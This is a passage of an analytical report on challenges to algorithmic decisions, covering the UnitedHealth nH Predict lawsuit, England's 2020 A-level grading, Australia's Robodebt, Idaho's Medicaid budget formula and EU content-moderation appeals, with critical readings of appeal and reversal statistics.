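| HealthCare.gov plans, after treatment, 2024 | About 85 million | 0.3% | 34% | 0.1% to 99.8% |

The marketplace appeals show almost nothing about how many denials were wrongful. Many of the denials also gave patients little to appeal, which makes the low appeal rate less alarming. A quarter of the reasons insurers reported were administrative, such as duplicate claims or missing information, and only 5% concerned medical necessity. Some claims also count as denied even though the insurer paid a new claim for the same treatment.

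### The nH Predict lawsuit

Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old from Wisconsin, broke his leg and ankle in May 2022. UnitedHealth paid for his care in a nursing facility from 1 to 20 July and then stopped, saying further days were not medically necessary. His family appealed without success. They say they paid $12,000 to $14,000 a month to keep him there until he died a year later.

In November 2023 his estate became the lead plaintiff in a proposed class action against UnitedHealth and its subsidiary naviHealth, which developed a tool called nH Predict. The tool compares a patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical function with records of six million earlier patients to estimate how long the patient will need to stay before going home. The plaintiffs allege in their *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024) that UnitedHealth used these estimates to cut off payment, overriding the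 patients' own doctors. They cite reporting by the news site STAT that managers set a target of keeping stays within 1% of the predicted number of days, and disciplined or dismissed employees who deviated. For a 20-day stay, 1% is about five hours, so the target presumably applied to averages across many patients.

The lawsuit is best known for the claim that nH Predict has a "90% error rate". The plaintiffs base this on an allegation, made "upon information and belief", that over 90% of denials are reversed on appeal by the insurer or an administrative law judge. American lawyers use that phrase for claims they believe but cannot yet prove. Even if the figure is right, it is the reversal rate among appealed denials, not the error rate among all denials. The plaintiffs also allege that only about 0.2% of patients appeal, so the two figures are compatible with anything from 0.2% to almost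 100% of denials being wrongful.

The 0.2% figure is also a questionable comparison, because it comes from KFF's analysis of marketplace plans in 2021. The Medicare Advantage rate for 2024 is more than fifty times higher, but it isn't quite the right comparison either. It covers appeals to insurers over prior authorisation, while many of the plaintiffs' disputes were about ending a stay and went to outside reviewers. Those reviewers rejected most of the appeals described by three of the plaintiffs, Glennette Kell, Carol Clemens and Frank Perry. These few cases can't establish the overall success rate, but they are a reason not to assume that almost everyone who appeals wins.

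The plaintiffs also allege that UnitedHealth usually does not contest cases that reach a judge, and pays so that no case gets to the Medicare Appeals Council. If so, the 90% figure is weaker still, because some reversals reflect the company's legal strategy and not the merits of the patient's case. In its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), UnitedHealth denies the allegations about appeal and reversal rates.

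The company's main defence is that nH Predict is only advisory. According to UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), naviHealth employs about 2,000 care coordinators, such as nurses and physical therapists, who can approve care but not deny it. They refer doubtful cases to one of about 122 physicians, who apply Medicare's criteria to the individual patient without relying on the tool. The coordinators use nH Predict to plan the patient's discharge, for instance by arranging home care.

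They also use it to help set the dates on which they review whether a patient still needs to be in the facility. These reviews can lead to denials, so the tool's role in scheduling them matters even if the rest of the company's account is true. A patient with a short predicted stay may be reviewed earlier, and so risk losing coverage earlier, than a similar patient with a longer prediction. Even an entirely independent physician could be seeing the case only because of the tool's estimate.

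As in the Uber case, the dispute is largely about what the humans actually did. The best evidence would be the dates when coverage ended. If they clustered around the tool's predictions even where patients' medical notes supported a longer stay, it would be hard to believe that the physicians decided independently. Researchers would also want to know how often physicians approved more days than the tool predicted.

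### Where the case stands in late 2026

In February 2025 the court dismissed most of the claims because the federal Medicare Act overrides the state laws they relied on. Two contract claims survived. UnitedHealth stated in its plan documents that clinical staff and physicians make coverage decisions, and the court will have to decide whether the company kept to that, but not whether each patient needed more care.

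In its *Order* (2026) of 9 March, the US District Court for the District of Minnesota gave the plaintiffs access to much more information than any individual appeal would have. UnitedHealth has to hand over documents on how nH Predict works, what its designers wanted it to achieve, and whether they meant it to replace physicians' judgement. It must also hand over records from its internal AI review board and any projections of savings on post-acute care (care after a hospital stay) from buying naviHealth. The plaintiffs did not get the source code or the underlying data.

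In the order, the court cited a Senate investigation which found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for post-acute care more than doubled after it started using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. This is probably the strongest public evidence that something changed, but UnitedHealth brought in naviHealth's staff and procedures along with the tool, so the increase cannot be attributed to the software alone.

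By September 2026 no court had certified the case as a class action or ruled on whether nH Predict made the decisions. In its *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026), issued in May, the US District Court for the District of Minnesota gave the plaintiffs until 31 December to ask for certification and set the earliest trial date at about 6 December 2027. Both dates may slip, because the court has since extended one of the plaintiffs' deadlines by a month and asked both sides to propose changes to the others, according to a *Minute Entry* (2026) of 1 September.

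At the same hearing, the court let UnitedHealth add a new defence. UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants’ Motion to Amend* (2026) invokes the filed-rate doctrine, under which courts generally refuse to award damages that would in effect change a price regulators have approved. This could be a serious obstacle, because the plaintiffs argue that members overpaid for insurance that did not include the promised review by clinicians.

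Other insurers face similar lawsuits. Potter (2026), in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*, mentions one against Humana, which also used nH Predict, and another against Cigna over a different system. The Cigna plaintiffs allege that doctors denied claims in batches, at about one per second.

### Why so few patients appeal

Many insured people don't know they have a legal right to appeal to a government agency or an independent medical expert. In a 2023 KFF survey of insured adults, only 40% said they had this right, while 51% were unsure and 9% thought they didn't. The share who knew was 34% among people with marketplace plans and 58% among those on Medicare. About one in ten people who had had a problem with their insurance in the past year had filed a formal appeal.

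Lack of knowledge can't fully explain the low appeal rate. More than half of Medicare members knew they had the right to appeal, but only 11.5% of Medicare Advantage denials were appealed. While patients wait for a decision, they may get worse if they leave the nursing facility or have to pay the bill if they stay. The higher levels of appeal can take years, and Lokken died while his appeal was pending.

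Winning an appeal may not help for long either. Kell had emergency surgery on her leg in August 2023, and UnitedHealth stopped paying for her nursing care after about two weeks. She appealed and won on 27 September, but UnitedHealth had sent her a second denial the day before, covering the following period, and the reviewers rejected her next appeal in October. She says she paid about $10,000 herself. When her doctor recommended more nursing care after another operation in November, she went home instead because she expected further denials. The plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth instructs its staff to issue a new denial immediately after each successful appeal. The company denies this.

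Hospitals and doctors get a larger share of denials reversed when their own income is at stake. *Variation in medical claim denials*, an analysis of bills for care already provided, shows that Medicare Advantage insurers initially denied 10.5% of claims for professional services but eventually reversed 61% of those denials. Only about 9% of prior authorisation denials end in a successful appeal to the insurer. Some of the difference is probably because billing errors are often easy to correct. But providers also employ staff to get claims paid, and few patients in nursing facilities have similar help.

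Services such as Fight Health Insurance and Claimable now use AI to draft appeal letters for patients. They could plausibly help people who are too ill or too unsure of the procedure to write their own, though a letter cannot pay for care in the meantime. A high success rate does not by itself show that a service helps, because one that won 80% of its Medicare Advantage appeals would only match the average for all such appeals. A better test would offer the tool to a random half of patients with new denials and compare how many in each half eventually got the care.

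Other software is designed to prevent denials. *A machine learning framework for predicting healthcare insurance claim denials* describes a model trained to warn providers before they submit a claim. In a test on 139,615 billing lines not used in training, it flagged about 76% of those the insurer later denied. It was much worse at predicting the reason for a denial, and its first choice was correct in only 27% of cases. Such a tool can make an appeal unnecessary when the claim contains a mistake. But when the insurer's rule is at fault, providers learn to adapt to the rule and the insurer never hears an objection.

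### Whether reversals change the insurers' systems

An insurer that learned from its reversals should gradually stop issuing the kinds of denials it keeps overturning, and its reversal rate would probably fall. In Medicare Advantage, the reversal rate stayed above 80% every year from 2019 to 2024, and the share of requests denied rose from 6.4% to 7.7% between 2023 and 2024. Some companies may have improved, but these totals show no sign that insurers in general have learned much from appeals.

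Insurers have little financial reason to change how they use algorithmic tools. Out of every 100 denials, they reverse about nine on appeal and keep the savings from most of the other 91. When they lose an appeal, they generally pay only what they would have owed anyway. Outside reviewers can restore a patient's coverage but, as the *First Amended Class Action Complaint* points out, they can't order an insurer to change how it uses a tool.

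UnitedHealth made one relevant change. It says that care coordinators have not used nH Predict in prior authorisation reviews since May 2023, although they still use it for patients already in nursing facilities. The company gives no reason. The change came two months after STAT published its first investigation of the tool and six months before the lawsuit, so the lawsuit cannot have caused it. New federal rules on prior authorisation were also about to take effect. The investigation, the new rules or an unrelated business decision could explain the timing, and the internal documents that UnitedHealth now has to produce might show which.

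The company also reduced the number of services that need prior authorisation and exempted some providers with a good record. In 2025 many insurers joined a voluntary initiative to improve the process. These changes could prevent many denials. They followed years of criticism from doctors, journalists and Congress, and KFF does not attribute them to appeals.

One bill in Congress would penalise insurers that overturn too many of their own denials on appeal. The penalty would give them a reason to get the first decision right, but they could also avoid it by rejecting more appeals. That would be harder if the penalty counted only reversals by outside reviewers.

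### Rules on AI in coverage decisions

Since 2024, Medicare Advantage insurers have had to apply the same coverage criteria as traditional Medicare where those exist. In February 2024 the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, explained that insurers may use algorithms to assist with decisions, but each decision must reflect the individual patient's medical history, the doctor's recommendations and the clinical notes. Under this guidance, for example, an insurer can use software to predict how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital, but cannot end coverage based on that prediction alone.

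Using nH Predict in the way the plaintiffs allege would break this rule, while using it in the way UnitedHealth describes would probably comply. A patient who receives a denial letter has no way to tell how the insurer used the tool, so enforcement depends on regulators inspecting insurers' records.

Under other federal rules, insurers have had seven days instead of 14 since January 2026 to answer a standard request for prior authorisation, and they must publish the share of requests that they approve, deny and approve after appeal. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* notes that Medicare Advantage insurers already reported much of this to the government. More of the information is new for marketplace plans. None of the published information shows which denials involved AI. The government is also extending the use of AI to traditional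 Medicare through a trial in six states, where it helps review requests for services that the government considers prone to fraud or abuse.

Several states have gone further. Under a California law in force since January 2025, only a physician or another qualified health professional can deny care as medically unnecessary, and an AI tool cannot base its conclusions solely on data about groups of patients. Texas prohibits insurers from using automated systems to make such denials, even in part. Since July 2026, Arizona has required a medical director to review each such denial personally and use independent judgement. The Arizona wording addresses the problem alleged in the Cigna case, where a doctor technically signed off on every denial.

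These state laws do not protect the patients in the nH Predict case, because federal law overrides most state regulation of Medicare Advantage. Most of the plaintiffs' claims failed for the same reason. Employers that pay their workers' medical bills directly and hire an insurer only to administer the plan are also largely exempt from state insurance law. These laws therefore mainly help people with state-regulated insurance, including marketplace plans.

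## Government algorithms challenged by students, tribunals and courts

In August 2020 England's exam regulator dropped a grading algorithm four days after students received its results. Australian officials kept using an unlawful debt calculation for about three years after tribunal members began ruling against it. A federal court in Idaho struck down a formula for disabled people's care budgets in 2016, and the state had not replaced it by early 2026. None of these systems resembled a modern AI model, and the Australian one consisted of little more than dividing by 26. But people challenged them through the same channels they use against newer systems, and the public records of these cases are unusually complete.

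### England's A-level grades

When the pandemic closed schools in 2020, the government cancelled A-levels, the exams that decide most university places in England. The regulator, Ofqual, asked teachers to estimate the grade each student would most likely have achieved and to rank the students in each subject. It expected teachers to be generous, so it adjusted the estimates statistically.

In larger classes the algorithm used only the ranking of students and did not use the teachers' grades. It started from the school's results in that subject over the previous three years and adjusted them for how well this year's students had done in earlier exams. From this it predicted how many students would get each grade, then assigned the grades in rank order. Suppose it predicted two As, six Bs, eight Cs and four Ds for a chemistry class of 20. The student ranked third would get a B, even if her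 teachers were certain she deserved an A. Very small classes kept their teachers' grades because there was too little past data. This favoured private schools, where small classes are more common.

Students received their results on 13 August. The Guardian reported that the algorithm had lowered 39.1% of about 700,000 teacher assessments in England and raised 2.2%. That is roughly 274,000 lowered grades, about 24,500 of which fell by two grades or more.

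Students could not appeal their 2020 GCSE, AS or A level grades themselves. Their school had to appeal for them, mainly on the grounds that the exam board had used the wrong data or failed to follow its procedures, according to Ofqual's *Appeals for GCSE, AS and A level* (2020). A week before results day, Ofqual added that a school could also appeal if it had expected a very different pattern of results from previous years, for example because a year group was unusually able. HEPI's *A-Levels 2020* (2020), a blog post from a higher education think tank, called for a broader right to appeal against any grade that seemed unfair, if there was convincing evidence.

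The existing grounds for appeal did not help the student ranked third in chemistry, because her data were accurate and the board had applied the algorithm correctly. In the terms used by Freiesleben and colleagues, her B was epistemically correct, however good a chemist she was. HEPI's proposal would have been hard to apply because nobody had sat an exam, so there was no script to re-mark, and most students' best evidence was their teacher's grade. Reviewers who accepted that evidence would have had to reverse most of the algorithm's other reductions on appeal too, but if they rejected it, hardly anyone could have won.

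The government gave way on 17 August, and students received the higher of their teacher's grade and the calculated one. The exam boards could switch quickly because they already had the teachers' grades. The drawback was that results rose further, when they had already set a record under the algorithm, with 27.9% of entries in England, Wales and Northern Ireland graded A or A*.

Students had been protesting, lawyers were threatening to sue, and Scotland had reversed its own downgrades on 11 August. It is unclear which of these mattered most. Formal appeals are unlikely to have had much effect, since exam boards had no time to decide many of them in four days.

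By mid-November schools had submitted 1,355 appeals over A-levels and AS-levels (a qualification usually taken a year earlier), 1,235 of them on the ground that the school itself had sent in wrong data. Exam boards upheld 77% of the appeals, but that figure mostly reflects schools' clerical mistakes and is almost no evidence about the algorithm. The appeals changed 1,420 grades, while the government's reversal restored nearly 200 times as many. This comparison is a little unfair, because schools had no reason to appeal against downgrades the government had already cancelled.

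### Robodebt

Australian welfare payments depend on how much a person earns each fortnight. In 2015 the Department of Human Services began comparing the earnings recipients had reported with their annual income in tax records, looking for overpayments as far back as 2010–11. The tax records did not show when in the year someone had earned the money, so the software divided the annual figure by 26 and treated the result as the person's income in every fortnight, a method known as income averaging.

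Suppose a woman earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year, lost her job, and claimed benefits for the second half, correctly reporting no income. Averaging her earnings over the year gives A$1,000 a fortnight, so the software would calculate that she had failed to report A$13,000 while on benefits. She would receive a demand for repayment unless she could prove otherwise, often with payslips several years old. Averaging is reliable only for people with a steady income, and many people claim benefits because their income varies.

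Government lawyers had advised in 2014 that this would not be legal. According to the law society journal LSJ, a royal commission (a public inquiry that can summon witnesses) later found that the 2015 cabinet proposal did not mention the legal obstacles.

From 2016, the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which reviewed government decisions, ruled for a series of people who challenged their debts, the minister for government services said in the Australian Department of Social Services' *Questions on the Robodebt Royal Commission*. Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the tribunal, made several of these rulings in 2017. But each ruling settled only one person's debt. The royal commission found that the department "felt free to reject the reasoning in those decisions" and kept averaging people's income, The Canberra Times reported.

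The department could have appealed to the tribunal's higher tier, which would have made the cases public. It did not, so other people with similar debts had little chance of learning that the tribunal had rejected the method. The department kept the scheme despite losing individual cases, much as UnitedHealth allegedly pays patients whose cases reach a judge.

The rulings did not necessarily reach the right officials either. A former manager of the department's appeals branch told the royal commission that nobody could read all 13,000 decisions the tribunal made each year, even in a branch of 400 people (The New Daily (2023)). She had not read the 2014 legal advice. A clerk who recorded the reason for each defeat could still have shown, without reading all 13,000 decisions, that the department kept losing over the same calculation. Amsterdam's civil servants described a similar gap, but the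 consequences in Australia were far worse.

A Federal Court case finally stopped the scheme. Madeleine Masterton, a nurse, sued in early 2019, but the department recalculated her debt as zero and argued that the court had nothing left to decide. Her lawyers at Victoria Legal Aid then brought a case for another woman, Deanna Amato. In November 2019, the government conceded that Amato's debt had no lawful basis, and the department stopped raising debts based on averaging alone. The link between the lawsuit and the change is unusually clear, although other lawyers were also preparing a class action.

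By then the government had wrongly recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people, or about A$2,000 each. Several people had killed themselves while the government pursued them for debts they did not owe.

The class action settled for A$1.2 billion in 2020, according to The New Daily (2023). Most of this was refunds and cancelled debts, and only A$112 million was compensation. The claimants went back to court after the royal commission uncovered new evidence, and in September 2025 the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million, subject to the court's approval.

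In July 2023, the royal commission made 56 recommendations, several of which aimed to stop officials from ignoring relevant tribunal decisions again. The government accepted all 56, some only in principle. Two years later, the Australian Council of Social Service, an anti-poverty group, complained that the government had not implemented all of them (Open Forum's *Key Robodebt RC recommendations still not implemented two years on*).

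### Idaho's home-care budgets

Medicaid, the US public health insurance for people with low incomes or disabilities, pays for carers who help adults with developmental disabilities live at home instead of in an institution. In Idaho, an assessor scores what each person can do, and a formula converts the scores into an annual budget. After a new formula cut their budgets, a group of participants sued the state in January 2012 in *K.W. v. Armstrong*.

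The state's health department said the reasons for the cuts were trade secrets, according to *K.W. v. Armstrong*, a case summary by the ACLU of Idaho, which represents the participants. The department later offered to share the information with the 12 people then suing if they promised to keep it secret, but they refused, Associated Press (2016) reported. If they had accepted, everyone else in the programme would still not have known how the state had calculated their budgets.

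The court stopped the cuts and ordered the department to disclose its formulas, and an appeals court upheld the decision in 2015. The injunction restored more than $16 million in assistance and let participants return to their highest budget since July 2011 (ACLU of Idaho's *Injunction will restore over $16 million in assistance to adults*).

The participants' main argument was that the state had denied them due process. Under the US Constitution, a state cannot take away someone's property without a fair procedure, and courts treat benefits a person is entitled to as property. The participants could therefore win by showing that the state had cut their budgets arbitrarily and given them no fair chance to object, without having to prove what the right budget was or design a better formula.

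In March 2016 the US District Court for the District of Idaho found the formula unreliable and arbitrary and the letters announcing the cuts inadequate, according to its *Memorandum Decision & Order* (2025). It also required the department to make sure, before confirming a cut, that each participant had someone suitable to help them. Many participants could not manage an appeal alone.

The two sides then settled, and the court approved the agreement in January 2017. The department promised to introduce a new, constitutionally adequate budget tool, ideally within two years. Until then, it would keep using the old formula, but participants could choose their earlier budget if it was higher. They could also get help with appeals and see their full assessments.

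With advice from a working group that included the participants' lawyers, the department chose an assessment called the SIS-A. The department missed the two-year goal, and in December 2020 the court set a deadline of June 2022. The department missed that deadline too, partly because Idaho had accepted extra federal pandemic funding in 2021, on conditions that would have required it to run the old and new assessments side by side. It decided to wait until the conditions expired in March 2024, and did not ask the court for more time.

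Meanwhile, the participants' lawyers had asked to see the SIS-A user manual, but its publisher refused to release it. The court ruled in August 2023 that using the assessment while keeping the manual secret would be unconstitutional, and confirmed this in March 2024, according to ACLU of Idaho's *Medicaid holds online update on assessment tool* (2025). The publisher stopped working with Idaho. The department had to begin again because of secrecy over the replacement, twelve years after the original dispute over trade secrets.

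In March 2025 the court held the department in contempt. Judge Lynn Winmill found that it had made serious efforts to comply but had not taken every reasonable step, though he called the question close. He ordered it to pay the participants' lawyers for monitoring its progress for a year, but refused to change the interim budget rules because he thought this would further delay the new tool. After more than 13 years on the case, he said that "federal courts aren't at their best when supervising complex settlement agreements".

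A court-appointed expert, known as a special master, is now helping to choose another tool. In September 2025, three candidates remained and the department expected to announce its choice by the end of the year, according to the Idaho Council on Developmental Disabilities' *Community NOW!*. But in a January 2026 paper for legislators, the Idaho Legislature's *Residential Habilitation Budget Reduction Option Overview* (2026), officials said the search was still under way and wrote that they had gone "back to square one".

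The delay has also given legislators an argument for cutting payments to companies that provide care at home. Legislators approved higher rates for these companies in 2022. In 2026, some argued that part of the money was meant for new services and a budget tool that never arrived, and the state withdrew $21.8 million of it from July. One provider warned that the cuts would force some companies to close (Idaho Capital Sun's *Idaho lawmakers dodged Medicaid expansion repeal* (2026)). Participants whose budgets are formally protected could therefore still find it harder to get care.

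In 2016 a scoring tool called RUGs sharply cut home-care hours for nearly half the people in an Arkansas Medicaid programme. Lawsuits showed that the tool failed to account for some medical conditions, and the state switched to another tool, ARIA, in 2019. Litigation continued until a 2023 settlement, in which Arkansas agreed to pay damages and explain any future reductions in detail.

### A study of 43 challenges

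Pi and colleagues looked for patterns across many such disputes. They drew candidates from news reports, the AI Incident Database (a public collection of reported harms) and two earlier academic studies, which gave them 87 cases after they removed duplicates. They kept those that fit their definition of contestation and stopped adding cases once they were learning nothing new about how such disputes unfold, ending with 43.

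One researcher built a timeline for every case and recorded who objected, to what, how the organisation responded and what happened. Two others each checked half the cases. They disagreed with the first researcher on 12 cases, mostly because they had found further evidence. All three then discussed those cases until they agreed.

The study groups the organisations' resistance into six types.

| Response | Example |
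|---|---|
| Denying responsibility | Workday argued that it only supplied hiring software and that employers made the decisions |
| Denying or playing down harm | The robotaxi company Cruise left out of its first reports that a car had dragged a pedestrian |
| Restricting ways to object | Arkansas argued that people had to exhaust its own appeals before going to court |
| Defending the algorithm | Boris Johnson, then UK prime minister, called the A-level system "robust" |
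| Withholding information | Teachers in Houston could not examine the proprietary formula that rated them |
| Conceding a little, or delaying | Amazon appealed against a French fine for monitoring warehouse workers and carried on in the meantime |

Robodebt is not among the 43 cases, so it is a small test of these categories. The department's conduct fits the last category reasonably well, since it accepted defeat in individual cases and kept the system. But the category does not quite capture how the department benefited from not appealing, which kept the tribunal's reasoning out of public view.

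The Idaho case is a reason not to treat every delay as resistance, since from the outside an agency that is struggling can look much like one that is stalling. Pi and colleagues list it as an example of an organisation postponing reform. The judge, who knew the details far better, did blame the department for deciding on its own authority to wait, but he also found that it had chosen the SIS-A reasonably and that nobody seemed to have foreseen the problem with the manual.

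Pi and colleagues also identify five factors that affected how the 43 disputes turned out:

- how tangible the harm is, and how easily people can trace it to a particular organisation;
- whether the objectors form coalitions and attract public attention;
- what it would cost the organisation to give in, and whether it has a workable alternative;
- whether a court or regulator can enforce a change; and
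- whether objectors present the problem as one person's bad luck or as part of a wider pattern.

These factors explain the A-level reversal well. Hundreds of thousands of students received their results on the same morning, knew whom to blame, and faced the same university deadlines. The government could also readily use teachers' grades instead. Robodebt caused tangible harm too, and every letter came from the government, yet it lasted for years. This may be partly because people received their letters at different times and each saw only their own case. To abandon averaging, the government would also have had to collect fortnightly pay records and give up money it expected to recover.

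Pi and colleagues also overstate their case when they write that a strong coalition cannot make up for the lack of an enforceable legal mechanism. England withdrew its grades without a court order, although the threat of lawsuits may have helped. Idaho had nearly everything the study recommends, including an organised coalition, a due-process argument and a judge who kept control of the case for years. It still lacked a replacement tool that the publisher, the state and the court could all accept, and supervising the design of a new formula is much harder for a judge than forbidding an existing one.

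The study is more accurate about how individual remedies relate to system changes, which often come separately. Australian tribunals cancelled people's debts for about three years while the department kept averaging. Idaho restored people's budgets but never replaced the formula. System change can also come first, as at Character.AI. In England, students got their corrected grades because the government dropped the algorithm, so the remedy and the system change were practically the same event.

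By the study's coding, 16 of the 43 cases ended with an organisation abandoning a system or project, and in 12 of those nobody received compensation or had an earlier position restored. The figure of 12 overstates how often victims went without redress, because it includes cases where there was little to compensate. New Zealand's government halted a model for predicting child abuse before using it on families, and Apple cancelled a plan to scan users' photos for child abuse material.

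The coding also has some mistakes. Pi and colleagues list Idaho's formula as abandoned, though the court's 2025 order shows the state was still using it. They record a wage dispute at McDonald's as ending in compensation within a year, but their summary of the same case describes the legal proceedings as ongoing. Errors like these matter a good deal when counting outcomes, though they have little effect on a list of tactics.

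Even with perfect coding, 16 out of 43 would not be a success rate. The researchers relied on public sources, so they missed complaints that organisations quietly settled or ignored. They also chose cases for variety and drew on earlier studies, including one on abandoned algorithms that they cite for 14 of the 43 cases and half of the 16 abandonments. The cases also cannot prove that the five factors caused the outcomes, because the researchers derived the factors from the same cases and already knew how most had ended. A better test would be to rate new disputes on the five factors at the start and see how well the ratings predict the outcomes.

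### Abandoned algorithms that return

*The Fall of an Algorithm* (2024), by Johnson and colleagues, examined the events leading up to organisations abandoning algorithms, and provided 40 of the cases that Pi and colleagues considered. It also found that abandoned systems can "reincarnate" elsewhere, so a campaign may get rid of a particular product while the organisation keeps looking for another way to do the same job.

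Sometimes the organisation buys or builds a replacement, as Arkansas did with ARIA. In other cases it gets the same service from someone else. New York's police, for example, banned the use of Clearview AI's facial recognition in 2020. In June 2024 a city fire marshal secretly ran a Clearview search on their behalf to identify a suspect from a protest at Columbia University. A judge dismissed the resulting case a year later, citing surveillance misconduct.

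A government can also change the law to keep the system. In February 2023 Germany's Federal Constitutional Court struck down the legal basis for HessenDATA, a police data-analysis system built on Palantir software. The state of Hesse amended its law later that year, and a civil rights organisation filed a new complaint in 2024, arguing that the changes did not go far enough. In 2019 San Francisco became the first US city to ban government use of facial recognition, but in March 2024 voters weakened the city's oversight rules by letting police adopt surveillance tools first and seek approval within a year.

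A suspended system can return in a better form. The South Korean company Scatter Lab suspended its chatbot Lee Luda in January 2021 after it produced hate speech, and released a new version the following year along with an AI ethics checklist. Defensible systems are also sometimes abandoned. In 2024 New Zealand's health service dropped a tool that gave some weight to ethnicity when ranking patients for surgery, even though a review had found it ethically justifiable.

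An agreement about an algorithm can also cover its replacement if it regulates the decision the algorithm is used to make. Houston's teachers sued over the formula that rated them, and in 2017 the school district agreed not to use the formula's scores to dismiss teachers who had no way to challenge those scores. The agreement named that formula, so it might not have covered a new one. Arkansas's duty to explain future cuts in care should be harder to avoid, because a person who loses hours of care needs the explanation whichever tool the state used.

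## Appeals against automated content moderation in the European Union

Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci counted 353 million moderation decisions by eight large social media platforms in the first 100 days of the EU's public database of such decisions, in late 2023. At that rate, the platforms make as many decisions in about two weeks as American Medicare Advantage insurers made on prior authorisation in all of 2024, which was nearly 53 million. The moderation decisions range from deleting a post to showing it to fewer people, and software makes many of them.

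The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms, requires platforms to fill the database. Its strictest rules cover services that reach 10% of the EU's population every month (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*), but all except the smallest companies must let users appeal. When a platform restricts a post or an account, it must send the user a statement of reasons. Article 20 gives the user an internal appeal, and Article 21 lets them take the dispute to a certified body outside the company. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, these articles do not require users to show that software alone made the decision or that it affected them seriously. Platforms must also publish how many people appeal and how many win.

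In August 2026 the European Commission added ChatGPT to its list of very large search engines. The listing does not in itself entitle anyone to appeal against a chatbot's answer, because Articles 20 and 21 of the Digital Services Act are written for platforms that publish users' posts.

### One removed photograph

In December 2025, a Czech photographer who takes artistic nudes complained to a dispute body in Dublin because Facebook had removed one of their pictures. The photographer had blurred the nipples, as Facebook's owner, Meta, requires. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report April 2025 to March 2026* (2026) describes the case but does not specify whether software or a person removed the photo.

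Facebook's statement of reasons had to name the rule the photo had supposedly broken, give the facts behind the decision, disclose any use of automation and explain how to appeal. Users of large platforms are therefore more likely than jobseekers to learn that software was involved. But a statement can cite the nudity rule without disclosing that the software failed to detect the blurring.

The next stage is the internal appeal, which is free and stays open for at least six months. Qualified staff must supervise these appeals, and the platform cannot decide them solely by automated means. Software could still sort the appeals and draft the answers while a person approves each one in a few seconds. In October 2025 the Commission reached the preliminary view that Facebook and Instagram did not let people explain their appeals or add evidence, so a photographer could not have pointed out the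 blurring.

Users can also go to an outside body without appealing internally first. Appeals Centre Europe judges whether a platform followed its own rules, taking human rights into account. It leaves disputes over illegal content to other bodies, such as Impress Dispute Resolutions (2026), which opened in September 2026. The centre asks the platform for the disputed post, because outsiders cannot see deleted posts. If the platform does not send it within 30 days, the centre may rule for the user by default.

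In this case the centre saw the photo, disagreed with Facebook and recommended restoring it for adults only. Meta did so in March 2026, about three months after the photographer complained. The centre makes no general observations on policy in its rulings, so it did not use this ruling to ask Meta to check whether other blurred nudes were being removed.

### What the internal appeal figures count

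In the Digital Services Act's first two years, users appealed 165 million moderation decisions through platforms' internal systems, and platforms reversed 30% of them, or almost 50 million, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). The appealed decisions include some made by software and some made by people. If the eight platforms in the early study had kept up their pace, they would have made about 2.6 billion decisions in those two years, and users would have appealed roughly 6% of them. The true share is probably lower, because the appeals total also covers many other services.

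According to the platforms' own reports for the second half of 2025, compiled in Maynard's *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*, very large platforms decided 45.3 million internal complaints and fully or partly reversed their original decisions in 17.7 million of them, or 39.1%. This rate is not directly comparable with the earlier 30%, because it includes partial reversals and may cover a different mix of services. TikTok, Meta and Google account for most of the complaints. Google Search alone logged 17.8 million, so including or excluding a single service can change the result substantially.

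Platforms must publish an error rate for their moderation software. Meta has used an "automation overturn rate", the share of its automated removals that it later reversed. This probably understates the true error rate, because removals that nobody challenged are counted as correct.

The Commission's 30% concerns restrictions on users' own posts and accounts. People who want a platform to remove somebody else's post seem to do worse. *Enforcement of the Digital Services Act (DSA)* (Arimont, 2026), a question to the Commission from a member of the European Parliament, cites a test by HateAid, a German organisation that supports people who face abuse online. When platforms refused to act on HateAid's reports, 24% of its internal complaints succeeded in 2024 and only 7.2% in 2025. Even after HateAid had used every available remedy, only 57% of the content it had reported as illegal was removed.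 One organisation's reports cannot represent all users, but these results are a reason not to apply the 30% to everyone who complains.

### Rulings by outside bodies

Eleven certified bodies now hear disputes under Article 21. Appeals Centre Europe has published figures for two 12-month periods that overlap from October 2025 to March 2026, so the figures cannot be added together.

| Appeals Centre Europe | April 2025 to March 2026 | October 2025 to September 2026 |
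|---|---|---|
| Disputes received | More than 24,000 | 43,000 |
| Eligible for review | 12,400 | More than 19,600 |
| Decided after seeing the content | 2,907 | Nearly 5,000 |
| Share of those decided against the platform | 59% | 74% |

In the year to March 2026, the centre also made 7,378 default decisions, 72% of its total. Nobody had reviewed the content in these cases, so it would be misleading to count them as rulings on the content and conclude that platforms were wrong 88% of the time.

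Most defaults concerned suspended accounts. The centre received more than 4,600 eligible disputes over suspended Facebook and Instagram accounts, and Meta sent the relevant content in fewer than 100. Platforms sometimes told the centre that they could not find the content. When reviewers saw the content behind a suspension, they sided with the user about 35% of the time. If the other cases were similar, most people who won by default would have lost had reviewers seen the content. But platforms may have been more willing to send content when they expected to win.

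Between October 2025 and September 2026, Appeals Centre Europe asked Google for more than 850 pieces of content. It received two that it needed in order to review material no longer online, according to its *Transparency Report Reveals Extent of Scams on Social Media* (2026).

The rise from 59% to 74% in the share of disputes that platforms lost partly reflects a change in the kinds of cases. EconoTimes' *EU Appeals Center Finds Rule Breaches in 86% of 1,000+ Scam Cases* (2026) reports that platforms lost 86% of disputes over suspected scams they had left online. Scams made up about 1,000 of the 5,000 cases, and platforms must have lost about 71% of the rest, so scams explain only a small part of the increase. Experienced organisations that submit carefully chosen cases in bulk might explain more.

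The report for the year to March 2026 allows a comparison between platforms. These figures cover only cases in which reviewers saw the content.

| Platform | Removed posts: rulings against the platform | Posts left up: rulings against the platform |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 187 of 341 (55%) | 329 of 599 (55%) |
| Instagram | 78 of 167 (47%) | 547 of 770 (71%) |
| TikTok | 41 of 83 (49%) | 353 of 564 (63%) |

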